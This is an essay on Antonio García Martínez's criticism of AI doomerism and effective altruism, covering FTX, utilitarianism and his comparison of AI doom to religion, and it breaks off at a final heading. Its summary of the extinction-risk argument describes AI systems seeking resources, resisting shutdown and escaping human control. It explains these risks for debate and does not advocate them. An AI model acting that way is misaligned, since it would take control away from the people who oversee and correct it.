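# Antonio García Martínez's critique of AI doomerism and effective altruism

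## García Martínez and the dispute over AI risk before November 2022

Antonio García Martínez is an American writer and advertising-technology entrepreneur, best known for *Chaos Monkeys* (2016), a memoir of Silicon Valley. He criticizes the belief that advanced AI may kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's future, a possibility usually called existential risk from AI. Opponents of that belief call people who hold it "doomers". He also criticizes effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and that funded much of the early research on AI risk. Most of his criticism dates from after November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and ruined the movement's most famous donor. Several of the ideas behind it are older and came from his thinking about religion.

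### Career and business interests

García Martínez abandoned a physics PhD at Berkeley and went to Goldman Sachs in 2005 to price financial products. He left in 2008 and later co-founded AdGrok, a start-up that helped businesses manage their Google advertising. In 2011 the AdGrok team went to Twitter while he went to Facebook, where he worked on early advertising products until 2013. His book *Chaos Monkeys* covers this period. Apple hired him for its own advertising group in April 2021 and dropped him the following month, after employees petitioned against the book's remarks about women. He said they had quoted him out of context.

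His newsletter, The Pull Request, covered "technology, media, culture, religion and the collisions therein". By the summer of 2022 he was writing there about how crypto services might fund themselves through advertising, and he later founded Spindl, a company in that business. Coinbase, the crypto exchange, bought Spindl, and since February 2025 he has been director of ads at Base, Coinbase's blockchain network. He is also listed as a host of the weekly podcast *Moment of Zen*, with Erik Torenberg and Dan Romero, but he appeared in only one of the eight episodes released between late June and early August 2025.

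None of these employers was mainly an AI developer, so he is not defending a product of his own when he attacks AI doomers. FTX was closer to his own work, since he was building a crypto company at about the time it failed. He grew up Catholic and announced in 2021 that he had converted to Judaism, and he draws on this history in his public arguments.

### An earlier alarm about AI

His first widely reported remarks on AI were gloomy. In August 2017 the BBC's *Secrets of Silicon Valley* gave more than five minutes to his fears, straight after a segment with Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. "Within 30 years, half of humanity won't have a job," García Martínez told the programme, as quoted by IBTimes UK. He compared the change to a self-driving truck about to run over the economy. He said there could be a revolt, because Americans own some 300 million guns, mostly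 in the hands of the people losing their work. The BBC's *Why one man left Silicon Valley and set up a survival camp* reported that he had bought land on an island near Seattle as a refuge.

Credible sources were making similar forecasts at the time. HuffPost Canada's *Ex Facebook exec warns of revolution caused by job automation* cited his alongside a 2013 Oxford report that put 45 per cent of American jobs at risk within two decades. His deadline is 2047, so it is too early to tell whether his main number is right.

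García Martínez's 2017 forecast does not plainly contradict his later scepticism. He described a race that technologists were winning against politicians, and in his scenario the violence comes from unemployed people. The extinction argument is about machines escaping human control, which his scenario does not include, and it reached the public largely through effective altruism, a movement he had not yet mentioned.

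### Effective altruism and the argument for extinction risk

Effective altruism took shape around 2010, partly among philosophers at Oxford. Its early advice was mostly about poverty, and included buying malaria nets, giving away a fixed share of one's income, and perhaps taking a lucrative job in order to give more. Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which defends the movement, describes it as a community that applies reason and evidence to improving the world as much as possible. Many but not all effective altruists also accept longtermism, the separate view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

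Effective altruists get from malaria nets to AI by simple arithmetic. If humanity survives, a trillion people could live in the future. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth a million lives on average (10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶), and very few charities for the living can match that. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change ends humanity at about one in a thousand, as Brennan notes. His figure for AI, in *The Precipice* (2020), was about one in ten over the coming century. A donor who believes both estimates will put a good deal of money into AI safety, the research on making advanced systems do what their developers intend.

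Effective altruism's largest donor was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which supplied most of the movement's money while keeping some distance from its name. Funding was also concentrated at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, a web forum where much of the argument over AI risk took place. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, its staff listed Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the main sources, with "a bunch" in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund. Lightcone also owed about $16 million to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for a hotel. Open Philanthropy never limited its funding to AI, and it continued to support work for people alive now as well as for future people.

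The argument that all this money answered has four steps:

1. AI may come to surpass humans at most intellectual work. No known law stops machine ability at the human level.
2. A capable system can have almost any goal. Skill at reaching ends does not settle which ends to pursue, so greater intelligence would not by itself bring kindness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis.
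3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which cannot fetch it if someone has switched it off. The robot needs no fear of death for this to hold, only the errand.
4. Developers cannot yet reliably set a system's goals. Training rewards behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then come apart elsewhere.

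Together, the steps describe a system much more capable than people, with a goal its makers did not choose and a reason to stop them from correcting it. As Brennan puts it, engineers switch off an ordinary faulty program and debug it, but this system may drive humans extinct to prevent that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher who founded the rationalist community around LessWrong, concludes that AI research should stop indefinitely.

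A sceptic can accept step 2, that bad goals are possible, and still think them unlikely. A sceptic can also doubt that step 3 applies to systems that do not pursue any single goal very hard, or expect developers to solve step 4 gradually, by fixing failures in weaker systems before they build stronger ones. But none of the steps depends on future generations or on adding up well-being. Eight billion deaths would be reason enough for concern. Brennan makes much the same point, arguing that people who worry about AI mostly expect it well before 2100, so they are not devoting their lives to a one-in-a-billion chance, and that they disagree with critics about facts. Longtermism helps to explain where the money went, but refuting it would not refute any of the four steps. Nor would refuting utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. García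 Martínez's early criticism concentrates on utilitarianism.

### Tom Holland's thesis

The idea García Martínez brought to the dispute owes most to the British historian Tom Holland, whom he interviewed in The Pull Request's *Christ and his endless resurrections*. The interview is undated but probably from 2021. It mentions the death of George Floyd, so it is later than May 2020, and the newsletter's archive does not list it among the posts of January to August 2022. García Martínez also describes his conversion as still in progress, which fits 2021. However, his remark that Passover and Good Friday had lined up "this year" fits 2022 better, because Good Friday fell on the day of the first seder that year, whereas in 2021 it fell later in Passover week.

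Holland compares Westerners to goldfish swimming in Christian water, a claim he sets out at length in *Dominion* (2019). According to the Claremont Review of Books, the book argues that practically every major movement in Western history has had a recognisably Christian spirit. In the interview, Holland also compares Christianity's influence to the invisible fallout from Chernobyl, which changed people who did not know they were breathing it. He thinks this is especially true of the West since the 1960s, when movements that considered themselves hostile to Christianity attacked it for Christian reasons.

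Holland's thesis rests on the strangeness of the crucifixion. Educated Romans could accept a single god, and they could accept a man becoming divine, since Augustus called himself the son of a god. But they thought the idea of a god who had died like a tortured slave was lunacy. Holland traces the moral authority of the victim in modern politics to that reversal. The passage about George Floyd is Holland's. He argues that most civilisations would not have cared about such a death, and that the West did because its central emblem is a man whom a great power tortured to death.

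García Martínez adds a comparison with Judaism. He calls Christianity "Judaism with product-market fit and a growth team", because the messiah and the coming kingdom of God are already in the Hebrew scriptures. He finds two ideas in Christianity that are new or nearly new. The first is the victim as hero, the belief that the last shall be first. The second is universalism, a morality addressed to everyone, which in Judaism has always been in tension with particularism, the special claims of one people. As evidence for the first, he cites Rabbi Akiva, whom the Romans flayed with iron combs. He says that paintings of a Catholic saint who died that way would show the saint holding the combs, but that Jews do not remember Akiva like that.

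Holland disputes the comparison. He argues that Christians invented the idea of "Judaism" as a religion separable from a people, and that Jews adopted it only in the 19th century. He sees rabbinical Judaism and Christianity as twins, both responses to the Roman destruction of the Temple. He also rejects the suggestion that Paul dropped the Jewish law to make his message more appealing. García Martínez concedes the first point and offers a better metaphor, two species that branched from a common ancestor.

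Effective altruism fits this frame easily. It gives a stranger's welfare the same weight as a neighbour's, and longtermism extends this to people not yet born, which makes it among the purest forms of universalism anyone has proposed. But nearly everything else fits too. If practically every Western movement is Christian in spirit, then so is the technologist's faith in progress, and a Christian pedigree cannot separate a sound worry from a silly one. Holland's history also has critics. The Freethinker's *Do as I say not as I do* (2025) opens with a Mexican mural of a prelate stopping an Aztec sacrifice, and an imagined remark in which he urges the priest to learn from Christians, who burn their victims alive.

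### What he said about effective altruism before FTX fell

In October 2021 García Martínez developed these themes in a long essay, The Pull Request's *Why Judaism?*, which circulated widely enough for the Jewish magazine Mosaic to feature it in *This Week's Guest* (2021). The essay mentions neither AI nor effective altruism, but it attacks utilitarianism as "ethics by Excel spreadsheet", a hack that can illuminate a trade-off much as microeconomics can help to price a cup of coffee. He writes that serious moral argument ends with someone pointing at a set of principles and asserting them on faith. He also holds that unchosen obligations to family, children and home town are what give life meaning. This is the particularist side of his contrast, and it is hard to reconcile with effective altruism, which asks donors to ignore such ties when they give.

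The essay also contains an early version of his later claim that AI doom is a religion. He writes that post-Christian societies in a panic fall back on "millenarian brooding about a coming apocalypse" and on revivalist enthusiasm for some utopian project. His examples are climate change and "wokeness", and he refers readers to Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, a history of apocalyptic movements in Christian Europe. This argument is in tension with what he told Holland. If belief in a coming kingdom is already in Isaiah, then apocalyptic thinking is not uniquely Christian, and he would need to explain why his diagnosis does not also apply to Judaism.

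García Martínez admits in a footnote that the essay was turning into "Why not secular liberalism?". In *A viral conversion story and the paradox of choosing to leave modernity*, the columnist Damon Linker pointed to a related weakness, arguing that a man who chooses Judaism knows he can also choose to leave it, so he has not escaped the modern condition he complains about.

Effective altruism comes up a year later in 18Forty's *Antonio García Martínez Optionality and Choosing Judaism*, a podcast interview about his conversion. 18Forty released it on 6 September 2022, about two months before FTX collapsed, so his objection to the movement did not begin with the scandal. He says the New Atheists were "kind of a failure" who left people with very little, and that effective altruists are their modern embodiment. His criticism is fairly mild, since he calls effective altruism "not a terrible idea,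 conceptually" and says cost-benefit calculations probably do work for something like housing policy.

His objections to utilitarianism are standard in introductory philosophy courses, as he says himself. Killing a newborn for its organs might save seven people, so a utilitarian calculation would favour it. A utilitarian should also prefer a hundred billion people barely above the poverty line to seven billion of whom many live comfortably. With invented well-being scores of 1 for each person in the first group and 10 for each in the second, the totals are 100 billion and 70 billion. He concludes that utilitarian calculation lacks "infinities", things that may not be traded for any amount of benefit. Judaism provides them as rules, and he asks where a utilitarian would get them.

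Brennan, writing later against a different critic, partly answers this objection by noting that such thought experiments belong to academic ethics in general and that many people who worry about AI reject the conclusion about the crowded world. Effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once it recommends something monstrous, because a mistake in the reasoning is more likely than a justified atrocity. But Brennan concedes that nobody has a principled account of when to stop following an argument, and that the subject makes everyone in the movement uncomfortable. García Martínez had found a real gap in a moral theory, but his remarks about effective altruism in the interview do not address AI.

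It is harder to tell whether García Martínez wrote about AI or effective altruism elsewhere before November 2022. His archive lists twelve posts from January to August 2022, on topics including Ukraine, free speech, crypto and advertising. No title mentions AI or effective altruism, which is weak evidence that the posts don't discuss them. The last post in the archive, "Would you die for the DAO?", published on 5 August 2022, is about crypto communities. After that, he made his case mostly on podcasts and on X.

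## After FTX: the case against effective altruism

Sam Bankman-Fried took up effective altruism as a student at MIT. The movement encouraged him to make as much money as he could and give it away (UNC School of Government, *Book Review* of Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite*). In 2016 he took the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income, and he later built a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, and then the exchange FTX. His fortune in 2022 was estimated at $24 billion (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*). That year he discussed giving $100 million to work on AI and pandemic risk (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Sam Bankman-Fried*). In early November 2022 a rival exchange, Binance, announced that it would sell its holding of FTX's own token. *Sadly, FTX* (Mowshowitz, 2022) notes that Binance sold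 none before the price collapsed, but customers rushed to withdraw and FTX could not pay them, because Alameda had been using their deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the entire staff of its charitable arm, the Future Fund, resigned, according to the movement's careers organisation, 80,000 Hours (2022). *Michael Lewis's Blind Side*, in Asterisk, puts the fraud at $8 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

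### What García Martínez said about it

Very little of García Martínez's reaction survives in his own words. He has no known posts on X about FTX or effective altruism from those months, and there are no known transcripts of the podcasts where the subject came up, so only the show notes remain.

The first episode of García Martínez's podcast Moment of Zen, *E1 w/ Marc Andreessen*, came out on 27 December 2022 and covered FTX, Twitter and OpenAI. Its notes summarise the scandal as "FTX = Enron + Theranos" and list a chapter a few minutes later called "DeFi/Web3 actually works". DeFi, or decentralised finance, means lending and trading through public software, without a company like FTX holding the customers' money. The notes do not mention effective altruism or show whether García Martínez, one of his co-hosts or Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the comparison. Utilitarianism played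 no part in the frauds at Enron and Theranos, so the comparison, if it is a good one, is a reason to doubt that FTX needs a philosophical explanation.

The podcast took up the movement directly on 26 February 2023, in Moment of Zen's *Disenfranchised men, AI Doomerism, and the Problems with Effective Altruism*. The guest was Amjad Masad, founder of the coding company Replit. These are the chapters that matter here ("SJ" is social justice):

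| Start | Chapter title | Speaker in the title | Overlap with García Martínez's views before FTX fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50:45 | "from New Atheism to SJ to EA to AI Safety" | None | Close: he had called effective altruists the modern New Atheists |
| 1:00:45 | "Criticizing Utilitarianism/Effective Altruism" | None | Close: he had attacked utilitarianism in 2021 and 2022 |
| 1:13:15 | "Antonio recommends converting to Judaism" | García Martínez | Close |
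| 1:14:30 | "Why is EA so popular in Silicon Valley?" | None | None known |
| 1:18:10 | "Why are EA just normie liberals" | None | None known |
| 1:30:15 | "Entryism" | None | None known |

García Martínez calls out Eliezer Yudkowsky in the 30-second chapter just before the one on utilitarianism, so he was probably still talking when the subject changed. The first two points are likely his, at least in part. Nothing connects him in particular with the last three, so it would be a mistake to quote "normie liberals" as his verdict on the movement.

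The points about politics are fairly weak, whoever made them, because a movement of liberals can be right about AI. Bankman-Fried did fit the description: 80,000 Hours introduced him as the second-largest public donor to Joe Biden's election campaign. The episode's last chapter on the movement is about whether right-wing effective altruism exists, and in August 2024 Moment of Zen linked to economist Samuel Hammond's essay "The EA case for Trump 2024".

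Entryism means joining an institution in order to redirect it. The chapter follows one on Robert Conquest's second law, which says that any organisation not explicitly right-wing sooner or later becomes left-wing. The speakers may therefore have meant that activists were taking over effective altruism, rather than that effective altruists were taking over other institutions. The second claim is now the common one, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel applied it to Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 saying that the labs were gambling with the survival of the species. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel argues that Coxon was a doomer long before he joined the industry, and that an organised network helped him choose the timing. If so, his resignation is weaker evidence than it looked, because he was not a neutral engineer alarmed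 by the work itself. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere, though, and Coxon's history does not affect whether that fear is justified.

García Martínez was running a crypto company when FTX failed, so he had a motive to blame effective altruism rather than the crypto industry. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not refute it. He had also objected to the movement before he had this motive.

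### The double-or-nothing bet

The best evidence that Bankman-Fried's philosophy was dangerous comes from an interview he gave ten months before the collapse, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). The economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said yes, provided the second Earth was a real addition. Cowen objected that if he kept playing, he would end humanity's existence. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

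The same game works with money. Each round multiplies the player's expected wealth by 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, so every round looks worth playing. After ten rounds:

- expected wealth is 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times the start;
- the chance of having anything left is 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%.

Both figures are correct. About one player in 840 wins all ten rounds and ends with 1,024 times the original stake, while the rest end with nothing. The average of about 1.22 times the stake (1,024 × 0.0012) comes entirely from that one player. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about seven times the starting amount, but the chance of having any money left is around one in 10²⁹. The rule that justified the first bet also justifies every later one, so someone who follows it never stops and is practically certain to lose everything.

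The usual remedy is to bet less. Suppose each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount to the player, so that value grows with the logarithm of wealth. The best fraction *f* of the pot to stake each round then maximises 0.51 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.49 ln(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.02. A player who bets 2% is never wiped out. Bankman-Fried thought such caution suited personal spending better than charity, because a second billion dollars can save nearly as many lives as the first. This is plausible for malaria nets, a cause much bigger than any one donor, but much less plausible for a small field that depends on a few donors, like AI safety in 2022. Rob Wiblin, who had interviewed Bankman-Fried for 80,000 Hours, later publicly clarified his own views on diminishing returns and risk aversion, and acknowledged weaknesses in how the episode had handled them.

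The bet shows what is wrong with maximising an average while ignoring ruin. It does not justify theft, because the calculation assumes that the player owns the stake. Bankman-Fried was gambling with his customers' deposits, and someone can be entirely neutral about risk and still think that was wrong.

Utilitarianism makes this limit hard to defend. Effective altruists believe that a dollar does far more good in an excellent charity than in a rich country's savings account, and if nothing else counts, that belief favours taking the dollar. A utilitarian can reply that thieves get caught, depositors lose their savings, and the scandal discredits every cause the thief supported, all of which happened with FTX. But that reply depends on estimates of the risks, and someone confident enough of not being caught will estimate them differently. García Martínez's complaint that utilitarianism has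 no "infinities" applies best here, because a flat rule against stealing does not require anyone to estimate the chance of getting caught.

There is some evidence that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at his trial that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into the theory. She was a cooperating witness who had already pleaded guilty, but her account agrees with what he told Cowen about risk. Another possible explanation is that FTX lacked basic controls. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier dealt with the remains of Enron, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls", in a declaration summarised in *What does the FTX bankruptcy affidavit tell us*. Missing controls explain how he could take the money more than why he wanted to. The philosophy probably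 made the fraud easier for him to justify, but it cannot have been sufficient to cause it, since thousands of people took the same pledge and did not steal.

### The movement's reply and its critics

William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, had been an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. In November 2022, he wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that if those involved had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". Passages in his own books warn against doing harm for the sake of a greater good. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was less protective of the movement. According to Beaty and Gamboa's headline, he blamed the effective altruist mindset.

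MacAskill's reply is right about the written doctrine but a little too convenient, because if anyone who does serious harm has by definition abandoned effective altruism, no scandal could count against it. An effective altruist makes much the same point in the forum post *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA*, arguing that this kind of defence works better for a set of ideas than for a set of people and organisations. The writer wants the movement to "develop an immune system" against what Ryan Carey calls "risky beneficentrism", roughly the drive to do as much good as possible combined with a large appetite for risk, which concedes a good deal to the critics. MacAskill was still answering questions on the subject in April 2024, when Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal* (2024) discussed whether Bankman-Fried had ever believed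 the movement's principles and whether he had applied utilitarianism naively.

The journalist David Z. Morris, who wrote the FTX book *Stealing the Future*, thinks the problem started much earlier, with an example from the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that a passer-by must save a drowning child even if it ruins an expensive pair of shoes, and so should also give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. In a draft chapter, *“Earn to Give” and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, Morris calls this allegory "subtly financialized" and argues that the movement's devotion to measurement led "inexorably" from there to earning to give, the advice to take a lucrative job and donate the proceeds. This explains well why an idealistic student went into finance. It may also partly explain why effective altruism is popular in Silicon Valley, where people are used to measuring things and many are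 already rich. But "inexorably" is too strong, because Singer published his example in 1972, some forty years before anyone built a movement around earning to give. The advice also only leads someone to a well-paid job, so Morris needs a separate argument to explain the fraud.

The writer Byrne Hobart has a different diagnosis, which Dwarkesh Patel restates to him in *Byrne Hobart and Dwarkesh Patel on hardcore believers*. Hobart suggests that many belief systems have a separate role for their most committed members. In Christianity they could become monks, who did little damage to anyone else. Effective altruism had no equivalent, and it encouraged people like Bankman-Fried to acquire as much money and influence as they could.

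### Who pays for the worry about AI, and who shares it

Critics of effective altruism often treat concern about AI as the movement's creation, which would presumably fade without the movement's money. FTX's collapse roughly tested this by removing one of the two largest donors almost overnight. Funding later recovered, growing by 50% in a year to about $2 billion annually by March 2026, with pledges up by 20–30%, according to a summary of Making Sense's *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026), an interview with MacAskill. The total includes global health, animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, so it is only an upper limit on the movement's spending on AI risk.

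The movement may receive much more money. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former insider and now one of its harshest critics, regards the AI company Anthropic as "basically an EA organization". In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) predicted that the company's IPO would send billions of dollars to effective altruism. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. If shareholders gave the movement 1% of that, it would receive $15 billion, more than seven years of its current funding. So as a claim about money, the critics' view is stronger than it was in 2022.

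It is much weaker as a claim about who worries about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, neither of them an effective altruist, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill has not become law.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026, is good evidence of wide distrust of one company, but only moderate evidence that existential risk worries people outside effective altruism. It declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI that it admits could escape human control. More than 1,000 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Few of them owe their careers to effective altruism. But the center took money from both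 Open Philanthropy and FTX in its early days, and people could sign without believing that AI threatens human extinction. Steven Pinker, who has mocked such fears for years, signed it, as did Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" co-founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible.

The attack on effective altruism has meanwhile moved from podcasts to the White House. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that in September 2026 senior figures in the Trump administration began blaming the movement for AI "doom". Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics told Fortune blaming the movement was a distraction from the public's own growing concern.

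Some of the people most worried about AI now attack effective altruism too. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, goes further in the essay *Suicidal Compassion*, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Hendrycks distrusts utilitarianism at least as much as García Martínez does, but sees it as another reason to fear AI.

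## The comparison of AI doom to religion

García Martínez described secular movements as religious before he wrote about AI. In a 2019 podcast interview, he touched on new religious movements within social activism. In September 2021, he talked to the geneticist Razib Khan (2021) about secular forms of Protestant Christianity in American life, including the "great awokening". He extended this comparison to AI in January 2023.

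### "Religion for nerds"

The phrase "religion for nerds" comes from the *Moment of Zen* episode of 8 January 2023. The episode's title lists "Amjad Masad on AGI as religion for nerds" and two other topics, which makes the phrase look like Masad's. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.) But according to the show notes, García Martínez thinks AGI dystopia is "religion for nerds", and the next topic in the notes is why people need end-times stories. The notes are better evidence than the title, because the podcast often titled episodes with the guest's name followed by a list of topics, but they are still a producer's paraphrase. García Martínez probably held the view, but no known transcript preserves his reasons, and Masad may have used the phrase first.

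The comparison was already familiar from the programmer Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", which Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) revisits. Cegłowski called the fear "Religion 2.0" and a "nerd Apocalypse" that offers immortality and a God that believers build themselves. He also argued that intelligence is not a single dial that someone can turn up, and that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier. These arguments challenge the idea that a smarter machine would be able to get its way, and they do not depend on the comparison to religion.

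García Martínez may have made similar objections in a debate that the podcast released on 29 January. Notes to a half-hour extract, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Empathy for AIs* page, list about a minute on "Antonio's skepticism about transhumanism", the belief that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits. However, someone can reject transhumanism and still fear AI. The next chapter, "Human tendencies color the debate about agency", is more relevant, but its title does not identify the speaker. If García Martínez was arguing that people project their own drives onto machines, he was challenging the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown. The usual reply is Stuart Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stay switched on even without human drives.

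The AI part of the 26 February episode lasted about fifteen minutes, according to Moment of Zen's notes. The speakers spent five and a half minutes on "AI doomerism" and nine and a half on a progression from New Atheism through social justice and effective altruism to AI safety. The thirty-second chapter on Yudkowsky came next.

The line gets the history of the idea in the wrong order. Yudkowsky was writing about how to make AI "friendly" by 2001, before Sam Harris published *The End of Faith* (2004) or Richard Dawkins *The God Delusion* (2006), and years before effective altruism had a name. The line works better as a history of the audience, since many people who joined these movements were young, secular and fond of argument. But the audience's background doesn't settle whether the ideas they heard were true.

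Yudkowsky gave a bleak, widely shared interview to the crypto podcast Bankless on 20 February, six days before the episode came out. The interview may have prompted García Martínez's criticism, but the notes do not mention it, and thirty seconds is too short to answer its argument. The link to the interview's transcript on the January debate's page does not show that the interview influenced him, because the debate came out three weeks before the interview.

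Two Moment of Zen episodes from 2024 mention new religion in their titles, but neither seems to compare AI doom to religion. *Antonio on Social Media, Journalism, and New Religions with Parker Thompson* is a rerun of the 2019 interview, so its "new religions" are activist movements and it is not a 2024 statement about AI. *Bryan Johnson on AI, (New) Religion, and God* is a new interview with an entrepreneur who spends heavily on slowing his own ageing and leads a movement called "Don't Die". The topics included religions as "death cults", longtermism versus engineering one's own longevity, and the role of faith, but no chapter title mentions AI killing people. Johnson's movement promises an escape from death, so it fits the label of a new religion at least as well as AI safety does.

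García Martínez is not known to have answered any of the four steps in the argument for extinction risk. The February episode has a three-minute chapter, "The right way to think about alignment", that is relevant to whether developers can set a system's goals, but the title does not indicate who was speaking. An episode of the podcast two weeks later included a chapter called "The case for AI safety", but the notes do not list him as a participant.

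### From resemblance to disbelief

Someone who calls AI doom a religion may mean that the movement looks like one, that people believe in the danger because they need a religion, or that the danger is not real. The comparison is persuasive partly because listeners go from thinking that the movement looks like a religion to thinking that the danger is not real.

Belief in AI doom does resemble religion, and Yudkowsky fits the role of prophet fairly well. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Émile Torres compares the moment when AI surpasses people to the Rapture, visions of AI apocalypse to the final judgment, and freezing bodies for later revival to resurrection. In Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan finds "striking resonances" between arguments over AGI and old Christian debates, but says he does not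 mean to undermine the cause of AI safety.

García Martínez is right to separate a warning's resemblance to religion from its truth, because true and false warnings can tell the same kind of story. A Social Science Research Council essay describes the stages of an apocalyptic story, which include a last-minute rescue and then a new era of peace. Its example of a secular rescue is scientists working out how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, even though that story is a cliché. García Martínez included climate change in his own list of millenarian panics in 2021, and the planet is warming regardless of how climate campaigners feel about it.

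The charge is also odd coming from García Martínez, who converted to Judaism and recommends it to others. He cannot think a belief is bad merely because it is religious. He probably objects that AI doom is a poor substitute for religion, because it has an apocalypse but lacks the family duties and fixed rules he values in Judaism. That could be a good reason not to live by the belief, but the belief could still be right about whether machines will escape human control.

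The claim about religious need is the most interesting part of his case. It is a debunking argument, one that tries to show that a belief is poorly supported because something other than evidence explains why people hold it. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. People believe in AI doom because they need a story about the end of the world.
2. That need would produce the belief whether or not AI was dangerous.
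3. So the fact that they believe it is no evidence that AI is dangerous.

The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, then learns that a group of clever people are warning about it. The listener should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 19 by how many times more likely those warnings are if the danger is real than if it is not.

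| Likelihood of the warnings if the danger is real, compared with if it is not | Listener's new estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Three times as high | 3/22, about 14% |
| 1.6 times as high | about 8% |
| The same | 5% |
| One third as high | 1/58, about 2% |

If a need for end-times stories fully explains the warnings, they are not evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 5%. To lower it, García Martínez would have to show that people with that need warn more often when there is no danger than when there is, and the need itself gives no reason to expect this.

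The 1.6 represents a partial success, which is more realistic. Suppose a fifth of the group would sound the alarm regardless, while each of the others has a 30% chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. The ratio is then (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.44/0.28, or about 1.6, so the alarm is still evidence of danger, but weaker evidence than it would be without the zealots.

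All of this concerns whether to trust other people's testimony, so it does not count against the reasoning of someone who has worked through the four steps and found them convincing. But most people cannot judge the technical questions themselves and have to decide whom to trust. The debunking would matter a good deal for them if its first premise were true.

The evidence for that premise is thin. According to the New Statesman (2025), Yudkowsky began as an ecstatic believer in superhuman intelligence, then decided that AI might be malign but that people could align it with human values, and only later became the leading voice of doom. He thus gave up a belief that could have served as a substitute for heaven. A defender of the theory could reply that an apocalypse meets the same need, because it makes the believer's lifetime the most important in history. That may be true, but if hope and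 dread both count as evidence for the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it.

Rationalists have made a similar complaint to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter who wrote about "Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion" in August 2025. The writer Zack Davis (ZMD in the transcript of their meeting) told Metz that he was pushing the religious angle too hard for a news article. The transcript, *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, also includes the objection that the analogy is not "an adequate explanation of what's going on in these people's heads", and that Metz needs to understand their ideas to see why those ideas moved them. Brennan is less bothered by the label, pointing out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. Brennan is in favour of religion if a community counts as one because its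 members work together for a better world.

The comparison to religion also fits accelerationists and AI companies, who have salvation stories of their own. The National Catholic Reporter quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on a future in which AI helps to defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty, perhaps within five to ten years. Christianity Today reports that his co-founder Jack Clark has wondered whether much of the enthusiasm for AGI is "misplaced religious impulses". If a religious motive were a reason to ignore the people who fear AI, it would be an equally good reason to ignore the people who promise paradise from it, and ignoring both would leave a listener's original estimate unchanged.

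### Forecasts that no observation could refute

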